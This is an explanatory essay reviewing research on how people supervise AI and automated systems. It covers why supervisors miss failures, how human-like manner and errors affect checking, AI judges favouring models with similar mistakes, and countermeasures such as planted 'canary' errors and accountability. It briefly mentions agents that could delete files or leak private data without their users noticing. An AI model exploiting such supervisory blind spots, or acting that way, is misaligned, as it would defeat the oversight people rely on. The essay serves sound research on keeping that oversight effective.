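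That reading rests on a gap of only 0.013. Because the score weights misplaced trust so heavily, it is roughly one minus the average confidence people would have in wrong answers. So people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%, which is nearly the same. A person who gave every model a 62% chance, whatever the question, would produce a score of about 0.38 for all of them.

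On this evidence, people had very little idea which questions a model would fail. But the test was hard, because they had seen only one of the model's answers, often to an unrelated question. Someone who has used a model for months has more evidence to judge by.

People seem to be better at predicting how well other people will do on a task than how well a language model will. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants used performance on one task to guess performance on another, and did this well for humans but poorly for a language model.

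One likely reason is that people treat competence as general. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against this. The assumption works well enough for people, since almost anyone who can do calculus can also add. But it leads people to trust a language model to a similar degree across different tasks (low functional specificity), however much they trust it on average.

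### Easy questions that go wrong

People who can't tell which questions a model will get wrong might just check the hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about geography. They ranked the questions in each task by how difficult people would expect them to be.

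In their title, "reliable" means that a model's errors follow a pattern people can understand and allow for. Reliability usually means the share of correct answers, which rose as models became larger and developers trained them to follow instructions.

Checking the hard questions is a partly sound rule, because nearly all the models made more errors as the questions got harder for people, but most of them also failed on some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on the easy ones, though it was almost perfect on easy science questions. The researchers give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92" until the user rewords the request slightly.

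Wrong answers also became harder to spot. Early models often gave no real answer to a question they couldn't handle, while later ones more often gave a plausible but wrong answer. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked the errors, even on difficult questions.

A model that improves only on hard questions can make a supervisor's checks look more useful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 2% of 800 easy questions wrong and 20% of 200 hard ones, making 16 easy errors and 40 hard ones. A supervisor who checks only the hard questions and catches every error in them finds 40 of the 56 errors, or 71%. A new version gets only 5% of the hard questions wrong and does no better on the easy ones. She now finds 10 of 26 errors, or 38%. She still misses 16 easy errors, so she is no worse off, but the errors she sees have fallen by three quarters, while total errors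 have fallen by just over half.

Both Vafa's and Zhou's groups tested models up to GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. It is harder to establish whether errors on easy questions have also become rarer. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores for all five, with errors concentrated in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. A supervisor could do well by checking the answers to those kinds of questions, but the test was multiple-choice and covered a single field. Different models also made identical errors on the hardest questions, so comparing one model's answers with another's might not have helped.

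Models can also be unpredictable when given the same task more than once. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on an assessment task in medical education. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. A teacher who tried such a model once and saw it work flawlessly would have no reason to expect a failure. She would probably notice if it later didn't finish the task, but she might miss a wrong mark.

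### Reacting to mistakes a person would not make

Researchers call this mixture of impressive successes and silly mistakes a "jagged frontier". One might hope that the mistakes would make people more cautious.

Mistakes lower people's opinion of a system. In the experiments reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track, and rated how well it did. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more than that when it missed someone a person would easily have seen.

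Participants may have assumed that the AI sees as people do, and so inferred that its vision must be very poor if it missed an obvious person. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, found evidence of this kind of reasoning in laboratory experiments. People treated an AI's failures at tasks that are easy for humans, and its successes at tasks that are hard for humans, as highly informative about its overall performance. This can lead them to reject a useful system, because an AI that fails at something easy may still be very good at other things. But a lower rating isn't always a mistake, because an AI that misses a person standing in plain view beside the track has a serious fault even if it does other things well.

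*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors also change what people do. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Those who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, a participant who wants to earn the most on average should bid 50 cents multiplied by the tool's chance of success.

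Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

Participants may have responded to the pattern even though the averages were similar. Someone who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, while someone who had seen the opposite pattern might have done the reverse, and both could have had the same average.

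Bids also varied less than the tool's error rates did. A participant who took those rates at face value would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, a range of 20 cents, while the actual average bids spanned only six cents. This looks like poor resolution, but participants may also have doubted their own ability, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and cautious people often pay less for a gamble than it is worth on average.

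Anthis and colleagues suggest that when a system's abilities are uneven, it matters whether they match what the user expected and how clearly the user can see what they are. A system can meet both conditions without resembling a person. A calculator, for example, is far better than any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet hardly anyone is surprised by what it can and can't do.

### A human-like manner

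Conversation, first-person speech, warmth, a voice or a face can also make a system seem human, whatever errors it makes. According to Anthis and colleagues, earlier research found that conversation and natural language make people more likely to see an AI as human-like, and that human-like robots, voices and on-screen figures affect what people expect and do.

People readily explain human-like behavior in human terms. *Position* (2024), a paper criticizing claims about human-level AI, describes the theory that people use their knowledge of themselves and others as a template for interpreting unfamiliar agents. They don't need to believe that a machine is human to do this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites a long line of experiments in which people applied social habits to computers while knowing they were computers.

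People may feel they understand a human-like system better than they do. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than an algorithm's when both are hidden from them. They attribute this partly to people projecting their own intuitive understanding of how to make a decision onto other people. If a human-like manner leads people to do the same with a machine, the machine will seem more predictable without becoming more predictable. This is an inference, though, because the researchers compared people with algorithms, not algorithms with different manners.

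Lee and See's review suggests another way in which a system's manner could affect trust. They divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The closest equivalents when people judge each other are ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. A warm tone may make a program seem well-meaning, and a fluent explanation may make its process seem sound, but a supervisor can't learn from either how often the program fails.

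Trust also tends to be sturdier when it has several grounds rather than one. Lee and See cite research on personal relationships suggesting that trust is less fragile when it is based on understanding someone's motives than when it is based only on their reliability. A supervisor who thinks of an assistant as well-meaning might therefore forgive failures that would make her suspicious of a plain tool. Whether this happens with machines is a separate question, because a friend's motives help predict what the friend will do next, while an assistant's friendly style may not predict its behavior.

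How confident a program sounds also affects how much people like it. Lee and See describe studies in which people with dominant personalities preferred software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A user's personality has nothing to do with whether the software's advice is right.

An expression of doubt is useful to a supervisor only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a program adds "perhaps" to 10% of its answers. If those answers contain 60% of its errors, she can find most of the errors by checking one answer in ten. If it adds the word at random or out of politeness, they will contain only about 10% of the errors. Both versions use "perhaps" equally often, so she can't tell them apart without also checking some of the answers that lack it.

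An AI that seems human can also lose users' trust. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a summary of a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux on an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers were less similar, by human standards, to the answers users expected. Users drew strong conclusions from these answers and trusted and used the AI less, even though the answers were no less informative than the other unhelpful ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that making an AI seem human can backfire because it encourages people to judge it as they would a person.

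If they are right, a human-like manner would make people lose more trust after a strange mistake and perhaps less after an ordinary one. But the summary only describes differences between the AI's answers. It doesn't describe a comparison between human-like and plain versions of the same AI, so the effect of manner is their interpretation rather than something they measured directly.

### Stated trust and actual checking

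Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people thought of a system or whether they wanted to use it, not whether they checked its output. Someone may use an assistant all day and still verify everything it produces.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people decide how much effort to put into a shared task based on how capable they think the AI is. In the model, people who overestimate the AI put in less effort and oversee it less. If a human-like manner made people think an AI was more capable, the model would predict less checking.

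Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In practice, the two are only loosely connected. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

In the diagram experiment, people who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams lowered their questionnaire ratings of how useful AI would be by more than people who had seen it fail on complex ones. Yet they didn't bid significantly less to use the tool. An experimenter who relied only on the questionnaire would have concluded that silly mistakes affect people's reliance on AI.

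Lee and See report that in a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. High scores should have predicted the reverse. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, as some research on trust between people has also found. A more trusting attitude to machines did not go with less checking in that study, so a finding that people like or trust a human-like assistant more would not be enough to show that they supervise it less.

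### Expecting more from a machine

A human-like manner might even improve supervision. If people expect machines to be more accurate than people, they may start with less trust in an AI that seems human, because people forget things and make careless mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* gives some support for this, since its participants tended to overestimate how well AI agents would perform relative to themselves. An assistant that reminded them of a human colleague might make their expectations more accurate.

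But people don't always expect more from machines. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites research from 2019 which found that consumers discount an algorithm's advice on tasks they regard as subjective, even where algorithms often perform better than people. The research had more than 1,400 participants in online laboratory studies and over 56,000 in online field studies. Seeming human might therefore raise people's expectations of a system that gives advice about holidays or relationships, but lower their expectations of one that does arithmetic or navigation.

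Seeming human may also affect how quickly people lower their expectations of a system after it makes a mistake. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people gave up on simple algorithms after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than they would have judged a human adviser. An AI that seemed human might be judged as leniently as a human adviser. Its supervisor would then start with modest expectations but lower them more slowly after a failure.

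When a system seldom fails, people do most of their supervising before the first failure, so modest expectations at the start could be valuable. But the benefit might not last. Lee and See note that in research on trust between people, general expectations matter most when a situation is ambiguous and matter less as a relationship develops. If the same is true of machines, a long run of correct work would gradually reduce any caution the human-like manner had encouraged.

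## Whether human-like AI behaviour would weaken supervision

A human-like manner affects supervision only if it changes how much people check or how many failures they catch. The argument that people would supervise human-like AI less well has four premises:

1. People check a system less as it comes to seem reliable and familiar.
2. Human-like behaviour makes a system seem more reliable or familiar than it is.
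3. Some serious failures remain that light checking misses.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost checking.

"Human-like behaviour" can mean a human-like manner or human-like errors, and a system can have one without the other. A chatbot may be warm and talkative but fail at things no person would get wrong, while a program that silently reads handwriting may confuse a 1 with a 7, as people do. The argument that human-like behaviour weakens supervision is more plausible for manner, which can change a supervisor's impression of a system without changing where it fails. If the errors are human-like, the supervisor's sense of knowing the system may be partly accurate.

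### The four premises

The first premise has good support when a system has worked steadily. People in the 1993 flight simulation caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Some AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described similar habits. One did not go through much of a coding agent's work "unless it is not working", and another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

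But this evidence is about systems with a good track record, which a friendly manner does not provide. Friendliness could reduce checking only by improving the supervisor's impression of the system, and people's stated trust is only loosely related to how much they check. The effect of familiarity is also hard to separate from that of reliability, because people seldom keep using a system that keeps failing.

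Support for the second premise is weak. Most research on human-like manner measures what people think of a system. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues partly tests the effect of human-like errors. Some participants saw the tool fail only on complex diagrams, as a person would, and they did not bid measurably more to use it than the others did. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five cents, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

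People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did behave as the premise predicts. Those who saw five errors bid significantly more when the errors were on complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons, though they corrected for making so many. If the result holds up, human-like errors mainly reassure people who know little about AI, and the effect may shrink as they learn more.

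Another objection to the premise is that people may expect more of a machine than of a person. If so, a system that seemed human would seem less reliable.

The third premise is well supported, at least for failures in general. Programmers supervising a coding agent missed many silent defects even after some checking. Mitchell and colleagues list more serious things an agent might do without its user noticing, such as deleting files or making private data public.

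Supervisors may, however, check more carefully when a failure would be serious. One interviewee said they would not directly use an AI's output for a high-priority task. Such caution helps when people know the stakes in advance, but an agent can delete the wrong folder during a routine clean-up that nobody thought important.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a single large enough benefit would refute it. The system might fail less often, the supervisor might catch more of the failures she looks at, or someone else might catch what she misses. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, human review fell sharply without a visible rise in repairs. The size of the benefit needed from any of these can be calculated.

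### How much would have to change

If a supervisor picks outputs to check at random,

undetected failures = failure rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of failures she notices among the outputs she checks. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Failure rate | Share checked | Catch rate | Undetected failures, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
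| Starting point | 1% | 60% | 70% | 0.58% |
| Checks less, catches less | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.90% |
| Checks as much, catches more | 1% | 60% | 85% | 0.49% |

If a human-like system led her to check a third as many outputs, and less carefully, undetected failures would rise by more than half. The system's failure rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.64% to bring undetected failures back to 0.58%.

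Most of the increase comes from checking fewer outputs. If the share checked fell to 20% and the catch rate stayed at 70%, the undetected failure rate would be 0.86%. If only the catch rate fell, it would be 0.70%. Once she checks less than 42% of outputs, even a perfect catch rate can't bring the undetected failure rate down to 0.58% if she picks which ones to check at random.

Making a system more human-like might itself reduce failures. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to make image-recognition models judge similarity as people do. They adjusted one model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to label a much larger set of pictures, and trained other models on those labels.

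On new sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with people's majority choice 36–57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66–69%. The retrained models also recognized objects better in several other tests. With only one labelled example of each category to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe a 1.6-fold improvement for one model. If both figures are for that model, its accuracy rose from about 16% to 25%, so its failures fell by about 11%. That is well short of 36%, but the photographs were unusually hard for models, and failures could fall by more or less in ordinary use.

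### Measuring whether errors are human-like

Judging similarity as people do doesn't guarantee making the same mistakes. Nor does being equally accurate, because two students can both score 90% on a test and get different questions wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in a paper that is also titled *Beyond accuracy* but is unrelated to the medical-education study, measure the overlap with a quantity called error consistency:

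κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong on a case. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases.

Suppose a person and a machine each classify 100 pictures and get 90 right. By chance, both would be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82. If five of each one's ten errors fall on the same pictures, they agree on 90, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

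Geirhos and colleagues applied this to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and several neural networks named the object in each picture. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network called ResNet-50.

They also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system that predicted the activity of real neurons well. Its κ was also 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. So a system can resemble a person by one scientific measure and still make quite different mistakes.

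These networks are old, and models trained on more data may since have become more like people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study that found an early trend in that direction.

Error consistency is also limited as a guide to supervision because it ignores which wrong answer was given. A machine that calls a cat a toaster counts as agreeing with a person who calls the same cat a fox. It also ignores the probability a model gives to each possible answer. Goel and colleagues developed a version that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes these probabilities into account.

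κ is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. If a person and a machine are each 99.9% accurate, they make ten errors each in 10,000 cases. Three shared errors would give a κ of about 0.3, and one shared error would give about 0.1. Researchers would need a very large sample, or a deliberately difficult one, to tell whether a highly reliable system makes errors on the same cases as people.

### Knowing where to look

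The opposing argument is that human-like errors make checking more effective. A supervisor knows which cases she finds difficult, and if the system fails on the same ones, she can check those most closely.

Suppose a system processes 1,000 insurance claims, 100 of which people would find hard, and gets ten wrong. If its errors are human-like, perhaps eight of them are among the hard claims, but if they are unrelated to what people find hard, only about one is. A supervisor who checks only the hard claims would look at about eight of the ten errors in the first case and about one in the second.

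Human-like errors may also be easier to interpret. People often swap two neighbouring digits when copying a number, and the resulting discrepancy is always a multiple of nine. A bookkeeper whose totals differ by 270 therefore has good reason to look for swapped digits. If a machine replaced a digit at random, the discrepancy would give her no such clue. Many existing office checks, such as asking for an account number twice, are also there to catch common human mistakes.

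A system's uncertainty might also be more useful. In the experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the original models' uncertainty about pictures from broadly different categories was almost unrelated to how long people took to decide. After retraining, the correlation was about 0.5. A supervisor who saw that such a model was uncertain would have some reason to think people find the picture difficult. But no supervisors took part, so the experiment can't show whether this would help anyone catch more errors.

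The calculus example from Vafa and colleagues showed that a system's fit with people's expectations can matter more than its abilities. They also found that a small language model could predict fairly well, from the text of two questions, whether seeing an answer to one would change a person's expectations about the other. A developer could therefore estimate how well a model's failures fit those expectations before anyone relied on it.

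This case assumes that how hard people find a task is a good guide to whether a system will fail at it. It was only a partial guide for the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, because most of them also failed on some questions that people find very easy. The more a supervisor trusted her own sense of difficulty, the less likely she would be to check the answers to those questions.

She can also know where to look for errors that aren't human-like. The program that went wrong only on tables split across two pages was nothing like a person, but anyone who knew about that pattern could find its errors by checking those tables.

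Someone could also tell her the rule. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment on three kinds of task that gave some people descriptions of an AI's failure patterns and compared how many errors they and people without the descriptions detected. If descriptions work well, human-like errors have little advantage beyond saving people the trouble of learning the pattern.

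### Shared blind spots

A supervisor who looks at the right case may still miss the error. If the system failed because the case is hard for people, it is hard for her as well.

Error consistency gives a simple estimate of the cost. If the supervisor and the system are equally accurate when they work alone, then the share of the system's failures that she would have got right is

her accuracy × (1 − κ)

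If a supervisor and the system she checks are each 90% accurate, and their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts (κ = 0), she would answer correctly in 90% of the cases the system gets wrong. That share falls to 84% at a κ of 0.07, which Geirhos and colleagues found between people and ResNet-50, and to 60% at 0.33, which they found between two people. If she and the system failed on exactly the same cases, she would catch none of its failures, however carefully she worked. These estimates assume that she reaches her own answer before seeing the system's. Seeing the system's answer first could make her do worse.

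Some kinds of error are also harder to spot. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that, before retraining, one model treated pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of plants and fruit with the same colours or textures. After retraining, it treated lizards as more similar to other animals. If models tend to confuse things they treat as similar, the retrained model would be less likely to call a lizard a leaf and more likely to call it a snake. Someone glancing through a list of labels might accept "snake", whereas they would notice "leaf" at once.

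Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much less a second opinion helps when it resembles the first. They had 145 people and five neural networks classify noise-distorted pictures of everyday objects and animals. They then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, taking into account how confident each was.

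People and networks often failed on different pictures. In some cases, all six people who saw a picture answered correctly with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks was correct. In others, most of the networks were right and hardly any of the people were. The underlying correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and a network, and about 0.7 for two people.

Their model implies that combining two equally good judges multiplies the strength of the evidence by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is this correlation. A second judge strengthens the evidence by 41% if the two are independent, by 20% at a correlation of 0.4, and by 8% at 0.7. A person could therefore gain more from a somewhat less accurate network than from another person.

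Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate people. Their result is an upper limit on what supervision could achieve, because a formula combined the answers and gave each the right weight, whereas a real supervisor has to notice the disagreement and decide who is right. The correlations also come from one task and may be quite different for language models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the correlation from the data.

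Goel and colleagues found a similar problem when the checker is another AI. They asked nine language models to judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing them the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

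In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This makes a second AI less likely to compensate for a less attentive person, which gives the fourth premise some support. The evidence is only correlational, and similarity was measured on multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't show that human checkers would favour an AI that makes the same mistakes they do, although the study was partly inspired by evidence that human recruiters prefer candidates with skills like their own.

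### When human-like errors help

Whether human-like errors help or hurt depends on how much the supervisor checks. In the insurance example, the supervisor checks the hard claims first and then picks from the rest at random. Suppose she catches half of the errors in the hard claims she checks and 90% of those in the easy ones.

| Claims checked, out of 1,000 | Human-like errors caught, out of 10 | Other errors caught, out of 10 |
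|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

She does better with human-like errors when she has time to check only a few claims, because knowing where to look helps her more than shared blind spots hurt her. If she checks everything, that knowledge no longer helps, and she does worse because of the blind spots. The numbers are invented, and different ones would move the break-even point of 600, but the pattern would hold whenever human-like errors are easier to locate and harder to recognize.

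A supervisor who checks 200 claims and catches 4.2 human-like errors leaves 5.8 undetected in 1,000, or 0.58%. This matches the earlier starting point, where she checked 600 random outputs and caught 70% of the failures she looked at. So she could check a third as much and do no worse, provided she spent the time on the hard cases. She would lose this benefit if she skimmed everything because she was familiar with the system.

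The table also gives every error equal weight. Checking mainly the hard claims catches more errors in total, but it is a poor policy if one of the two errors in the other claims would bankrupt the insurer.

### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment seems to have varied a system's manner and its errors separately and then measured what supervisors checked and which errors they caught. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes closest, but it varied only the errors and measured what people would pay to use the tool.

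A suitable task might be approving expense claims with an AI assistant that has compared them with the receipts. The researchers would first have a separate group do the comparison without the assistant, to find out which claims people get wrong and what mistakes they make. They would then build four versions of the assistant, each correct on 98% of claims:

| | Human-like errors | Errors people rarely make |
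|---|---|---|
| **Human-like manner** | chats in the first person, makes the recorded human mistakes | chats in the first person, makes unfamiliar mistakes |
| **Plain manner** | returns bare results, makes the recorded human mistakes | returns bare results, makes unfamiliar mistakes |

If the unfamiliar errors were scattered at random and the human-like ones were not, any benefit of human-like errors might come simply from their having a pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest comparing noticeable patterns with hidden ones, such as errors that occur only when a label contains unusual characters, and telling some participants what the pattern is. A similar comparison here could include a fifth version whose errors are unlike a person's but follow a rule that people can easily learn.

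The researchers would record which receipts each participant opened and how many errors they caught among those. They would also count the correct claims that participants rejected, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Another group would have to check every claim, which would show how hard each kind of error is to spot when participants can't choose which claims to check.

Participants would need to work several hours a day for a few weeks. Complacency appeared quickly in the 1993 experiment, but people may take much longer to feel that they know an assistant. Near the end, every version would make the same severe error, such as approving a payment of £90,000 against a receipt for £900. Half of the participants would get the error in a claim that looks difficult, and the other half in one that looks routine.

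If a human-like manner weakens supervision, participants with the chatty versions should open fewer receipts and miss the severe error more often, even though those versions are as reliable as the plain ones. If human-like errors help supervisors, participants who see them should catch more ordinary errors per receipt opened. Both effects could occur. People who had learned to check only difficult claims would be especially likely to miss the severe error, because it is in a claim that looks routine.

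Because each participant meets the severe error only once, the experiment would have to be large. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 50% to 35% would take about 170 people for each manner, or 340 in all. Testing whether the effect of manner depends on the type of error would take about four times as many people, if the two effects also differed by 15 percentage points. Participants should be asked about trust only at the end, because asking during the task might remind them to check.

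## Measures that keep supervisors checking

Employers whose staff already supervise automated systems can't wait for that experiment. What a supervisor checks depends on her motives, what she expects to find, how much effort a check takes, what the display shows about the current case, and how many checks she has to make. Employers and designers can change all of these. Researchers have tested some ways to do so, mostly on students in simulators.

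### Practice with real failures

Bahner and colleagues warned all the students in their spacecraft simulation that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for half of the students, while it detected all ten for the rest. Students in the first group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their record after each 20-minute practice unit.

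In the test that followed, the tenth fault was the first that the aid failed to report. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to react before a reading left its target range, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. These percentages seem to represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

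Three faults later the aid was silent again, and the gap between the two groups had almost vanished, at 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. So the training mainly let students experience their first failure where it could do no harm. This is valuable when a system is so reliable that a supervisor may only ever see one failure.

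The benefit was also narrow. At the last fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, every student had worked through two silent failures in that session alone. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look around more than other students when the aid reported nothing.

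Bahner and colleagues infer that people judge an aid's functions separately, although they note an older study in which distrust spread from one function to another. Judging functions separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity, is sensible, but it makes training harder because trainees have to experience every kind of failure that matters. A trainer can arrange that for an aid that only raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but a language model can fail in more ways than anyone could stage. For example, a programmer who has practised on code that ignores refunds may be no better prepared for code that exposes customers' addresses.

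It is also unclear how long the wariness lasts, because the students took the test in the same session as the training. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is weak evidence that alertness after a visible failure can fade quickly.

### Warnings, prompts and accountability

Warning people is far easier than staging a failure, so it would be useful to know whether a better warning could work as well. Skitka compared three briefings in her experiment with students working alone or in pairs. The most detailed one told participants that people rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both.

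| What participants heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check them, plus an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

Participants who heard the explanation followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those told only that they could check. Skitka reports that they also did better than those told only that they must check. The second comparison isolates the explanation, because both groups had orders to check everything, but its result is less certain. If each briefing went to 32 crews, the averages and spreads in her report imply a gap of about one and a half standard errors, which chance produces fairly often.

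None of the briefings changed how many unannounced events people missed. A wrong instruction can remind people of the briefing, but when the aid gives no alert, they have to keep checking the gauges unprompted while busy with another task. Bahner's students looked at more readings in quiet periods if they had experienced silent failures in training, so experience may help where a briefing doesn't. However, the studies used different tasks, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

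Half of Skitka's participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it made no measurable difference. That isn't surprising, because the word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so it couldn't help anyone decide which ones to check. Adding a second crew member also made no measurable difference to either kind of error.

Accountability has a better record. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier cost model, accountability makes the supervisor bear more of the loss from a missed failure. It should therefore work best on supervisors who knowingly accept risks to other people.

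What people are accountable for also affects how carefully they check. The engineers whose company told them to double their output were accountable for the number of pull requests they completed, which gave them a reason to hurry. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and having an AI agent's work approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. They haven't tested either proposal, but the cost model suggests that both would increase checking.

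### Planted errors

At many airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, and security staff learn afterwards whether they spotted them. An employer could plant errors in an AI system's work in the same way. The supervisor would then encounter errors more often, and the employer could measure how many she catches without waiting for real ones.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how large the first benefit could be. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten real failures, and a supervisor with a d′ of 2 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. With the best criterion for those conditions, she catches one of the ten. The employer then adds 100 outputs with planted errors, which makes one output in ten wrong. If she adjusts her criterion to the new rate, she catches four or five of the ten real failures.

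In return, the supervisor has to examine 100 extra outputs, and she raises about 18 false alarms instead of at most one. The method also works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since several laboratory attempts to weaken the rare-target effect have had little success. A supervisor who already gives misses their proper weight doesn't need the adjustment, and planted errors might only make her too suspicious.

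Measuring how well a supervisor checks may be the more dependable benefit of planting errors. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points. This estimate is crude, but it would show whether she is checking or just clicking through. With 100 planted errors, the standard error falls to under five points.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest giving supervisors who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They point out that canaries, like breaks and audits, don't depend on the supervisor's judgement at the time, so they still work when that judgement is failing. They also propose canaries for the agent. For example, someone could ask it to summarise a deleted file and check whether it responds that it can't.

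Bahner's results suggest that employers should choose planted errors carefully. If an employer plants only swapped digits, supervisors may become good at finding those but no better at finding other errors, even though their measured catch rate is very high.

Whoever plants errors must also keep them from causing harm. This is easy for approval requests, because software can refuse to run a planted command even if the user approves it. It is harder for a bug hidden in several hundred lines of code, which somebody has to record and then remove before it reaches a customer.

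### Handing the task back

A more direct way to keep supervisors involved in a task is to make them do it occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this with the same combination of tasks as the 1993 experiment. Some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, then gave it back to the automation.

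All participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Those who then took manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward. Control groups used the automation throughout.

The researchers also tried a selective version, in which people took over the engines only if they had been detecting too few failures. This also improved monitoring, and it makes more use of the automation because people who are still watching carefully can leave it on. Outside a laboratory, though, an employer can't tell who is missing failures unless failures occur. Very reliable systems rarely fail, so the selective version would depend on planted errors.

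The experiment doesn't show why manual control helped. Dealing with engine faults by hand may have reminded people that faults occur, or refreshed their understanding of how the engines behaved. Or it may just have broken the monotony, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's observers. In that case any change of activity might work, and an employer could choose one that is safer or more useful than manual control. A comparison group that spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped to separate these explanations.

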